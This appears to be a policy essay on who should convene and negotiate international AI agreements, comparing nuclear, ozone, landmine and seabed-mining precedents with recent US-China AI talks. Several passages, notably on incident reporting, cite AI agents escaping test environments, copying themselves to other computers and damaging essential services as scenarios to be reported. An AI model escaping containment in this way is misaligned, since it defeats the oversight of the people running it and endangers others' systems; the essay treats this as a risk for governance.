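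American officials and scientists finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June, added swift punishments for violators and allowed no country to veto them. His plan called for a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed that countries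 first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls.

On 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* called this "a historic agreement". But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

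The United States was the strongest country in the world and still failed to get its way, and its strength may have made agreement harder. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan* that American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Officials who believed in a long lead thought they could insist on their own terms. Amodei argues that a wider American lead in AI would leave more room to negotiate, but a government that feels safely ahead also has less reason to compromise.

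A neutral convener would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials also wanted to keep their bombs, because the United States was bringing its soldiers home while the Soviet army was still in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

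The United States also passed over a bilateral approach. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly, warning that the Soviets would not take a proposal from a group of nations seriously. The United States consulted Britain and Canada first. According to a historian cited by Wu, this may have looked like a conspiracy to Moscow. Stimson's advice is the closest precedent for starting with the United States and China. Nobody can know whether it would have worked, though Fischer, a former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) official who wrote the agency's history, doubts that Stalin would have accepted.

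The United States also tried something like a chip coalition, but with uranium. In October 1946 an American delegate suggested that the United States and its allies should control enough uranium that other countries would have to renounce nuclear weapons to get any. For several years the United States, Britain and Canada did buy almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union still built a bomb, and in 1963 South Africa broke with the other suppliers by selling uranium to France without conditions on its use.

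### The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1954 to 1956

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the great powers and use it for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union dismissed the idea, and in May 1954 the United States announced it would go ahead anyway. It negotiated a draft with seven friendly governments: Britain, France, Canada and four uranium producers. They planned to set up the agency first and invite other countries afterwards, much as Amodei proposed for his coalition of democracies.

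The plan changed in July 1955, when the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Other governments complained in the General Assembly that they had too little say. The eight sponsors therefore promised a conference open to all UN members and invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to help revise the draft beforehand. Another 36 governments sent written comments.

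The twelve met in Washington from February to April 1956. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, told the secretary of state that most of the text was based on American proposals. On the few important points where the group divided, India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union usually lost by nine votes to three. The hardest question was who would sit on the agency's board. India broke the deadlock with a formula that combined nuclear expertise with seats for each region. Wadsworth calculated privately that at least 13 of the 23 board members would side with the United States.

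Even so, the Soviet ambassador suggested a final vote on the whole text so that the group could announce a unanimous result. The Soviet government knew it was joining an agency with a pro-Western majority.

In September, 82 states came to the UN's headquarters in New York for the final conference. The UN provided the building and services, but the United States had sent the invitations on behalf of the twelve. Amendments to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, and delegations had only eight working days to propose them. Several developing countries compared the inspection rules to colonialism and won a small concession on plutonium. The wider conference otherwise changed little in the draft. According to *Atoms for Peace*, 70 states signed on 26 October. The United States had kept out the People's Republic of China, which did not join until 1984.

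Neutrality mattered in choosing a host for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have needed a neutral convener. The agency went to Vienna, in a newly neutral country on the border between the two blocs, which both governments could accept.

Stalin's death in 1953 and the end of the American monopoly on nuclear weapons help to explain why the Soviet Union agreed to join the IAEA in 1956 after refusing the Baruch Plan in 1946. But the United States was also asking for much less. The Baruch Plan would have put the most dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry under foreign control, while joining the IAEA obliged a country only to pay its share of the budget. Inspectors could come only if a government received help through the agency or asked for inspections.

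This made the agency easy to join but weak. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by 1957 the agency was unlikely to carry out any time soon any of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind, which included shrinking the American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. The US Congress preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to countries it trusted.

Inspections expanded later, partly because of an amendment that some delegations had thought naive. Thailand had proposed letting any state ask the agency to inspect that state's own nuclear activities. This clause became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Governments can therefore begin with a weak agreement and strengthen it, but in this case that took more than a decade.

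### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks on protecting the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies made for refrigerators and spray cans, destroyed ozone. In 1985 governments signed a general convention that set no limits on CFCs. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal in September 1987.

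Every government could attend the Montreal talks, and roughly 60 sent delegations. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, moved the hardest bargaining into small private meetings with the heads of the main delegations and proposed compromises himself. He openly pushed for deep cuts, so he wasn't neutral about the result. But he didn't represent a major CFC producer, so no delegation could easily accuse him of trying to win a market. For AI, a convener with no commercial stake may be easier to find than one with no opinions.

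Tolba also had powerful support. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and wanted strong international limits, and members of Congress were threatening trade restrictions against countries that refused them. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had come out in favour of international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The European Community, home to several large producers, wanted weaker limits.

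In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union signed in December. Developing countries got ten extra years, but China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for new equipment. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Every UN member eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

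So universal membership came last, after money and trade rules had made joining worthwhile. The negotiators also made sure the treaty would not start without the main users, by requiring at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption to ratify it before it took effect.

An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once countries with a set share of computing power had ratified it. According to the Scientific Panel, the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers is 75% American and 15% Chinese. A two-thirds threshold would therefore require the United States but not China, because the countries other than China together have 85%. Any threshold above 85% would require both. A government that feared being the only one to slow down could then ratify early, since it would not be bound until its rival had joined.

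### The landmine treaty, 1997

Canada convened the landmine talks after a UN-backed conference had failed to ban the weapon. That conference worked by consensus, and in May 1996 it agreed only on tighter restrictions. In October Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that supported a ban. Fifty took part fully and 24 observed. At the end Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister, surprised them by inviting them all back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist.

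Austria wrote the first drafts of the landmine ban treaty, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997. Jacob Selebi, a South African diplomat, chaired them under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. Campaigners attended as observers. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply, but the other governments refused. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty, including Britain and France. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign.

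For about 25 years, the Mine Ban Treaty seemed to show that a convener could succeed without the great powers. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines, and legal trade in them almost ended. Even the United States, which had not joined, hardly used them.

Russia, which had never joined the treaty, laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine after its invasion in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

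An example with invented numbers shows why the treaty lasted so long without the great powers and then lost members. Suppose a ban gives a country a benefit of 5 by protecting its farmers and children, and a loss of 2 by weakening its defences. The country gains 3 overall, even if its neighbours keep their mines. If an invasion becomes likely and the loss from weaker defences rises to 9, the country loses 4 overall by staying in the treaty.

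Middle powers could probably convene an agreement on testing AI models because testing, like giving up landmines in peacetime, would do little to weaken a state against its rivals. An agreement to pause development would probably be harder for them to convene, because a state that paused would risk falling behind, much as a state that gave up landmines next to a hostile neighbour would risk attack.

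### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Convener | Invited | Powerful states | What followed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy plan, 1946 | UN General Assembly, with an American plan | 12 states | United States in favour; Soviet Union abstained | No agreement, then an arms race | Neutrality, weakly |
| IAEA statute, 1954–56 | United States | 8 states, then 12, then all UN members | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and France joined; Communist China kept out | A weak agency that grew stronger | Power |
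| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | UNEP | All states | United States and European Community at once; Soviet Union within months; China and India in the early 1990s | Near-complete phase-out | Each view in part |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Canada | States that supported a ban | Britain and France joined; United States, Russia, China and India did not | Large cuts in stockpiles, then five withdrawals | Against power at first, for it after 2022 |

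The prediction that a convener needs neutrality fits these cases least well. The Soviet Union accepted an agency that its main rival had designed, because membership required little of it. Tolba's independence probably helped in Montreal, but he also had the support of the largest CFC-producing country.

Power helps more, though it is not always enough. The United States could start a process and keep it going, but it could not make the Soviet Union accept a plan that threatened Soviet security. Universal membership mattered most for spreading rules that a smaller group had already negotiated. None of the four cases began with all countries writing the main text together.

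### What four cases cannot show

Nobody assigned these conveners to problems at random. Governments may give the UN the problems they expect to solve and keep the hardest ones for themselves. Suppose there are ten easy problems, which any convener solves 80% of the time, and ten hard ones, which any convener solves 20% of the time. If the UN convenes talks on eight easy problems and two hard ones, it will solve about seven. If great powers take the other two easy problems and eight hard ones, they will solve about three. The UN would look about twice as successful, even though the choice of convener made no difference.

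National and commercial interests may explain all four results. Most countries wanted nuclear technology in 1956, and CFC producers could sell other products. The Soviet Union wanted a bomb in 1946, and Finland wanted mines in 2025. One could predict each outcome from these facts without knowing who convened the talks. The convener could still have affected how quickly governments agreed and how strict the rules were, but four cases are too few to measure that.

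The verdicts also depend on when someone makes them. In 1958 the IAEA looked like a disappointment, and in 2010 the landmine treaty looked like proof that great powers were unnecessary. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the much-studied events of 1946 are a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They suggest relying less on the final result and more on how officials formed beliefs and handled information.

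### How AI differs

Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades. A government that signs an AI agreement therefore also needs a law that binds its companies. This strengthens the case for involving the United States and China early. Of the four cases, the Montreal Protocol is the closest to AI, since private companies also made CFCs. But OpenAI has no obvious substitute for more capable models, whereas DuPont could replace CFCs with another product.

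AI also changes faster than treaties do. The IAEA's statute took effect almost 44 months after Eisenhower's speech, about twice the time between the Global Digital Compact and the UN's first Dialogue on AI. Canada's landmine process took 14 months from invitation to signature, partly because governments that opposed a ban could not block it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying the treaty again, and a large enough majority can bind the rest. An AI agreement could let its members update tests in the same way, which would help it keep up with rapid change. The US government would probably resist being outvoted on anything more important than tests.

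Verification may be the largest difference between controlling CFCs and governing AI. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the government took action. The scientists didn't need to enter a factory to discover the problem, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. Inspectors would need access to data centres or reliable information from the companies.

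Such access creates a dilemma that Zaidi and Dafoe also see in 1946. Monitoring that reveals enough to reassure a rival may expose secrets the rival could exploit. Neutrality could matter more in monitoring than it did in choosing a convener. Even if Washington and Beijing had negotiated the rules themselves, each might let a trusted third party examine a data centre that it would never open to the other.

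Finally, governments in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that governments agree on the danger of nuclear proliferation but not on the long-term risks of AI. The incidents of 2026 have brought them closer to agreement on the risk of escaping agents, which explains why reporting such incidents attracts more support than limiting capabilities.

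### Dividing the work among several forums

Governments may not have to choose one convener. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) consider it premature to consolidate AI governance in one body. They compare a system of many forums to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. If the UN process stalled, the G7 or a bilateral dialogue could continue. They accept that some forums would duplicate one another's work, but see the overlap as a series of experiments from which governments could learn.

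Different problems also need different participants. Nabil points out that autonomous weapons, surveillance and access for poorer countries belong to arms control, human rights and development, which already have their own institutions. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) likewise starts with the functions AI governance needs, such as common standards and scientific consensus, and then covers which existing institution to copy. Microsoft sells AI and would have to follow the rules, so it has an interest in how governments divide this work. Its argument is still reasonable, because a crisis hotline and a training programme have little in common.

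Existing institutions suggest a way to divide the work. The Scientific Panel could supply evidence to everyone, while the United States and China deal with incidents and limits on frontier models. Middle powers could make national tests compatible, and the Global Dialogue could give other countries a chance to object before a narrow agreement became a global rule. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier essay by the same group, favours this sort of arrangement, in which the UN sets out a shared vision and other efforts run in parallel.

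When there are many forums, small governments may lack the staff to take part, even if every country is a member. Suppose there are five forums, each holding four meetings a year, and each meeting takes one official three weeks including preparation. Attending all of them takes 60 weeks of work. A ministry with two AI specialists has about 90 working weeks a year, so it would have only 30 left for everything else, including regulation. A government with 50 specialists would use less than 3% of their time.

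Governments and companies can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements. If one forum requires a report on every escaped agent within a day and another accepts a voluntary summary once a year, a developer free to choose will prefer the summary. Something similar happened with nuclear technology. By the end of 1959 the United States had made direct cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and the Soviet Union was offering reactors without inspections, according to Fischer. Countries that wanted a reactor had little reason to go through the IAEA.

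Choosing another forum can also raise standards. Canada left the consensus talks on landmines because they were too weak, and got a ban elsewhere. The outcome depends on whether the governments that move want stricter rules, and whether the countries causing the problem follow them.

The comparison with the internet is least convincing for limits on dangerous models, because a limit has to cover every developer that could build the model, while a message can arrive by any one working route. Five forums that each cover most developers could still all miss the same one. Experiments are also a poor way to learn if a single failure could be catastrophic.

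Which forum people prefer depends partly on what they think of treaties. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), people who want firm thresholds mostly propose treaties, while those who think governments won't ratify one soon prefer voluntary standards in existing forums. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. Robinson (2025), as described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), tries to combine the approaches by proposing that the UN convene an international AI agency, but that the United States and China start negotiating at once so that an initial version exists by 2028. The IAEA came about in a similar way, though with a smaller role for the UN.

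Several forums would waste less effort if they shared a few rules. They could use one definition of an incident and accept the same report, so that a developer would file once and could not look for a forum with easier requirements. Governments would also have to decide which forum leads on each subject, and someone would have to convene that discussion.

### What to watch for until the end of 2028

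Power would look more important if the United States and China put their promised guardrails in writing and other countries then copied them. The incident channel is an early test. If it outlasts the trade truce and carries a real warning that the receiving government acts on, the two countries will have shown that they can cooperate without an outside convener. If a tariff dispute shut down the channel, that would be evidence against relying on them alone.

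If allies changed their own laws to gain reliable access to American models, that would be much stronger evidence that a US-led coalition works than more meetings and declarations would.

The UN's best opportunity is the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If Washington and Beijing both accepted a common text on keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that would be strong evidence for universal membership, especially if governments then used the text in their own laws. Another text limited to skills and infrastructure would suggest that the UN is better at spreading agreements than at starting them. The General Assembly could further weaken the case for universal membership by letting the Panel or the Dialogue lapse after its review in September 2027.

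The case for a neutral convener would be stronger if the United States and China accepted a draft from Switzerland or Singapore after rejecting each other's, or let the same third party test their models. A meeting in Geneva alone would be stronger evidence for the value of a neutral host than for that of a neutral convener.

If several forums can divide the work, they should start using the same definitions and accepting one another's test results. By the end of 2028, a developer should be able to meet every forum's reporting requirements by reporting an escaped agent once. If companies have to file five separate reports, or can avoid the strictest rules by choosing a more lenient forum, the drawbacks of dividing the work will probably have outweighed the flexibility.

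A serious accident could make all of this harder to interpret, because frightened governments might agree in whichever forum met next. It would then be worth checking which forum already had a draft, and whether governments adopted that draft or started again.

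## Should scientists or diplomats do the negotiating?

Whichever forum governments choose, they have to decide whom to send. Few people have both a diplomat's skill at reaching an agreement and a scientist's knowledge of what it has to cover. The first official AI talks between the United States and China went badly partly for this reason, although analysts disagree about which side sent the wrong people.

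### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that experts from both governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), two officials with technology portfolios led the American delegation. They were Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials also attended.

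Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other delegation, according to an official account that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The American and Chinese governments wanted different things from the talks. An American official told Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, that the aim was "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", with no joint statement. The Chinese delegation wanted the UN to lead global AI governance and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Americans complained about China's misuse of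 AI.

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the meeting for the presidents' agreement in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. That may be right, but the presidents could have agreed to this without the meeting.

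In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead finds the same fault on both sides. It argues that generalists from the diplomatic service and the NSC staffed the talks, and that neither government involved institutions able to test frontier models. It considers this the main reason the channel did not survive the change of president in Washington.

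The official statements name only the leaders and the agencies, so they cannot settle the matter. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, which fits Singer's account, but they worked on policy and did not test models. Yang ran a regional department, though his delegation included officials who regulate AI. Both accounts may be partly right if American technical staff accompanied leaders who were not technical.

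The Asia Society's explanation for the collapse is less convincing. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned within a week of the meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, regardless of who staffed them. Still, the two accounts suggest different remedies. If Singer is right, the Americans needed Chinese counterparts who could discuss a test result, while the Asia Society's account would mean that both governments also needed to send people who could act on that result.

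### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" to describe how the people who can evaluate AI models are not the people with the power to decide what happens to them. Suppose an American tester and a Chinese tester agree that a model copying itself to other computers should trigger a warning. They could not make a company report it. Two ministers could sign the same rule, but they would not know whether a particular model had broken it.

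| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks; the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyber risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes |
| Control companies | No settled owner, though the Commerce Department has export controls | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) for public AI services; other ministries for industry and crime |
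| Talk to other governments | State Department, Treasury | Foreign ministry, commerce ministry |
| Reach the leader | NSC, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Senior party officials such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

In Washington, CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models in general. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it can't stop a release. It has also been politically weak. Its new head was removed in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

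The Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in a top-secret setting since 2024. The NSA understands cyberattacks, but a spy agency would be an awkward choice to open talks with Beijing. A June 2026 executive order was meant to connect some of these bodies through classified tests, but it deals mainly with cyber risks, and companies take part voluntarily.

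China's CAC has more formal power than CAISI, since developers must register generative AI services with it and pass a security assessment. But its main work is controlling online content and data. Much of China's testing skill is in institutes that belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself and has no official authority. The foreign ministry can negotiate principles but cannot give orders to the CAC, the industry ministry or the army.

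Choosing counterparts is hard because CAISI is a single agency, while China has a network of institutes. If CAISI sent a tester, China would have to pick an institute and give it a mandate. One candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. Chinese officials might also object to CAISI because it has assessed Chinese models for the US government, in reports that the Asia Society says are sometimes politicised.

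The Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are deeper problems than the split between the people with expertise and the people with authority. But the split is easier to fix, because a president can quickly put an AI tester and a minister in the same delegation.

### Trade negotiators in charge

In 2026 the two presidents gave the preparations to officials who had authority but little technical expertise. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September AI talks in New York, together with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and China's top trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

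The foreign ministers handled conventional security. A week before the Shenzhen summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio discussed peace and denuclearisation with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, while Treasury Secretary Bessent set out the plans for AI, according to VOA. Bessent also announced the presidents' understanding on military AI.

This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He know each other, meet regularly and can take a question straight to their presidents. They are used to bargaining over detailed texts. Bessent also has good reason to care about AI safety, since he has warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

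But trade negotiators also have reasons to treat safety as one item in a larger deal. Bessent has said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the NSC wrote the November rule restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. His Chinese counterpart is therefore discussing safety with one of the people responsible for the restrictions Beijing most wants removed. Singer, like Sheehan, would rule out exchanging chips for safety.

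Treasury is also new to this work, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the other agencies. In May Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The officials' interest was enough to start the process, but someone else has to work out what a warning should contain.

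### The 1958 Conference of Experts

One option is to let scientists settle the technical questions first. Xu and Sun argue in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that foreign-policy and military people dominate unofficial dialogues on AI, and that collaboration between scientists could make the talks less political. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1958.

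That spring, President Eisenhower proposed that experts study how to detect nuclear tests before governments negotiated a ban. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the State Department sent the proposal without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, surprised most American policymakers by accepting.

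According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from their meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American scientists that their task was purely technical and that Washington would decide later whether a given detection system was good enough. In a separate *Memorandum of Conversation*, he acknowledged that the delegation "could not be freed from considerable political guidance". In practice it received very little. The scientists reported to Washington every day, but the State Department never told them what position to take.

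The three American members were James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories and the physicists Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. Their State Department advisers were fairly junior. The Soviet delegation also consisted mostly of scientists, but it included Semen Tsarapkin, one of the country's leading diplomats. He said nothing in the formal sessions, but the other participants could easily see that he had a crucial influence on the Soviet position. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent delegations too, but Scoville, who advised the Western team, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the meeting was in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

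The "technical" agenda included political questions. No affordable network of instruments could detect every explosion, so someone had to decide how large a secret test a country could risk missing. The scientists could estimate what a given network would detect, but the acceptable risk depended on what an enemy could learn from a small test. Eisenhower's administration had not settled on a size when the conference began. When the physicist Hans Bethe briefed the National Security Council on the subject, the council spent about 40 minutes on the military effects of a ban and about five on detection.

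Aircraft raised another political question. They could collect radioactive dust faster than ground stations could, but the Soviet Union didn't want foreign planes over its territory. The experts agreed that flights would mostly stay over the oceans, and that flights over a country could use that country's own planes with foreign observers on board. The Western scientists sent this wording to Washington for approval, the only time they did so.

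In August the experts recommended 170 to 180 control posts around the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. They concluded that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, and diplomats began negotiating a test ban on 31 October. The scientists had already largely decided how small a test could escape detection when they recommended the size of the network.

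The experts' 1958 report based its estimates for underground tests on a single explosion. When the United States carried out more tests that October, its seismologists concluded that small ones were harder to detect than the experts had thought. The chief Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the report as binding, so an American correction looked to him like an attempt to go back on an agreement.

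### How scientists came to disagree by nationality

The two sides sent scientists to settle the matter in November 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, studied the transcripts and found that they disagreed about instruments, theories and even which measurements to count. For an explosion of Y kilotons, the two delegations drew different formulas for the seismic magnitude M from overlapping data:

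- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly the size dropped on Nagasaki, the formulas give almost the same result, 4.95 and 5.07. For a 1-kiloton bomb, log Y is zero, so they give 3.65 and 4.2. A weaker signal is harder to tell from an earthquake, and there are many more weak earthquakes than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test. The Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

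If instruments could not identify 1% of these earthquakes and inspectors had to visit the site of each unidentified one, the American figures would mean 250 inspections a year and the Soviet figures only 30. A small disagreement about a curve had therefore led to a large one about how many foreigners could enter the Soviet Union.

Every scientist sided with his own country, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Bethe supported a ban, but he joined an opponent of the ban in arguing that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists argued in bad faith, or that the American government had told its scientists to disagree. With so little data, each group could sincerely choose the interpretation that suited its government.

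The talks ended without agreement, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. So scientists don't necessarily make a negotiation less political, especially when they have little evidence and the stakes are high. AI testers are in the same position, with few serious incidents to study and new models that keep changing the evidence. A technical annex on AI should therefore give a range of estimates and a date for revising them, so that nobody mistakes the first estimate for a promise.

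Diplomats working alone did not do much better. In 1962 eight non-aligned countries proposed an international commission of scientists to examine suspicious events. Their text left it unclear whether a country had to admit inspectors. The United States thought it did, while the Soviet Union thought each country could choose whether to invite them. The eight refused to explain what they meant. According to Jacobson and Stein, some of the eight countries' delegates feared that being more specific would take them beyond their technical knowledge.

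### A computer model of seabed mining

The Law of the Sea talks are a more encouraging example. In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating what companies should pay an international authority for mining metals on the deep seabed. Nobody had mined there commercially, so delegates knew little about the costs. Tommy Koh, a Singaporean lawyer and diplomat, chaired the group working on the financial terms and later led the whole conference.

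India, speaking for developing countries, proposed a fee of $60 million per site, due before mining began. The United States wanted no initial fee. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of the costs and revenues of a seabed mine, and Koh encouraged delegates to use it to test their proposals.

According to Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, the model suggested that India's fee, payable about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. But it also suggested that companies could afford some initial fee, contrary to what American delegates had heard from the industry. India and the United States both reconsidered their positions.

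An example shows why the timing of the fee mattered. Suppose a company's investors expect 15% a year, while the authority can earn only 5% on its money. A $60 million fee paid five years before mining starts then costs the company as much as $121 million paid at the start (60 × 1.15⁵), but would be worth only $77 million to the authority by then (60 × 1.05⁵). Any payment between $77 million and $121 million when mining starts would therefore be better for both than $60 million up front. Delegates arguing only about the size of the fee could easily miss this.

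The model was useful because delegates could use it to explore "what if?" questions and still make the decision themselves. In 1958 the scientists had to deliver one joint answer, which the Soviet delegation later treated as binding. The MIT researchers also gained credibility by producing results inconvenient for both sides. Their task was easier in one respect, because most delegations wanted mining to be profitable so that there would be something to share. The nuclear powers did not agree on how much inspection was desirable.

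The deal on payments did not last. The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining, and a new agreement in 1994 dropped most of the financial terms before any commercial mining had begun. Good technical advice had helped the negotiators agree, but the next American president was still free to reject the deal. *Tommy Koh on undersea sabotage* (Zoll, 2025) reports that Koh sees the convention's shortcomings but still thinks it was the best agreement possible.

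AI negotiators could build a similar tool for incident reporting. They would enter a definition of an incident and see how many warnings it would have produced in the past year, how many of those would have been false alarms, and which serious cases it would have missed. Both governments' testers could check the code, and each government could add its own secret data privately.

### Five questions about reporting AI incidents

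Even a seemingly simple agreement to report serious AI incidents raises at least five questions, which show whom a government needs in its delegation.

**What counts as an incident?** Suppose AI agents leave their test environments 1,000 times a year (the numbers here are invented). In 100 of these cases they enter another organisation's system, in ten they enter a system in the other country, and in one they damage essential services. Reporting all 1,000 would mean about 19 calls a week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. If only the case that damaged essential services were reported, officials couldn't learn from near misses. A company's security engineer knows roughly how common each kind of escape is, and a government tester can judge which are dangerous. The lead negotiator then has to choose the threshold for reporting, a decision Eisenhower's administration left to its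 scientists in 1958.

Testing the draft definition on examples would make it more reliable. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Both delegations could apply the definition to the same 20 invented cases and see where their answers differ.

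A company notices its own accident first but may want to keep it quiet, so a regulator has to make it report within hours and a tester has to check the company's account. Each government would probably have to judge whether its own companies' cases qualify under a shared definition. According to aisafetychina's summary of his views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

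A detailed warning could help someone repeat the attack, so Singer would withhold the methods developers use to make models disclose sensitive data, along with specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. The engineer can identify the company's secrets, but only a senior security official can approve the release of government secrets.

The US and China have not said publicly who would staff their channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A vice-premier and a treasury secretary can't staff it themselves, because noon in Beijing is 11 p.m. in Washington in winter, but a cyber-defence centre with people on duty all night could. The officials who run the channel should help write the procedure and practise it, because the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency,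 as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*.

A government that receives no warnings from its rival can't tell whether nothing has happened or the rival is hiding something. But it can learn a good deal by comparing any warnings it does receive with what it finds on its own networks.

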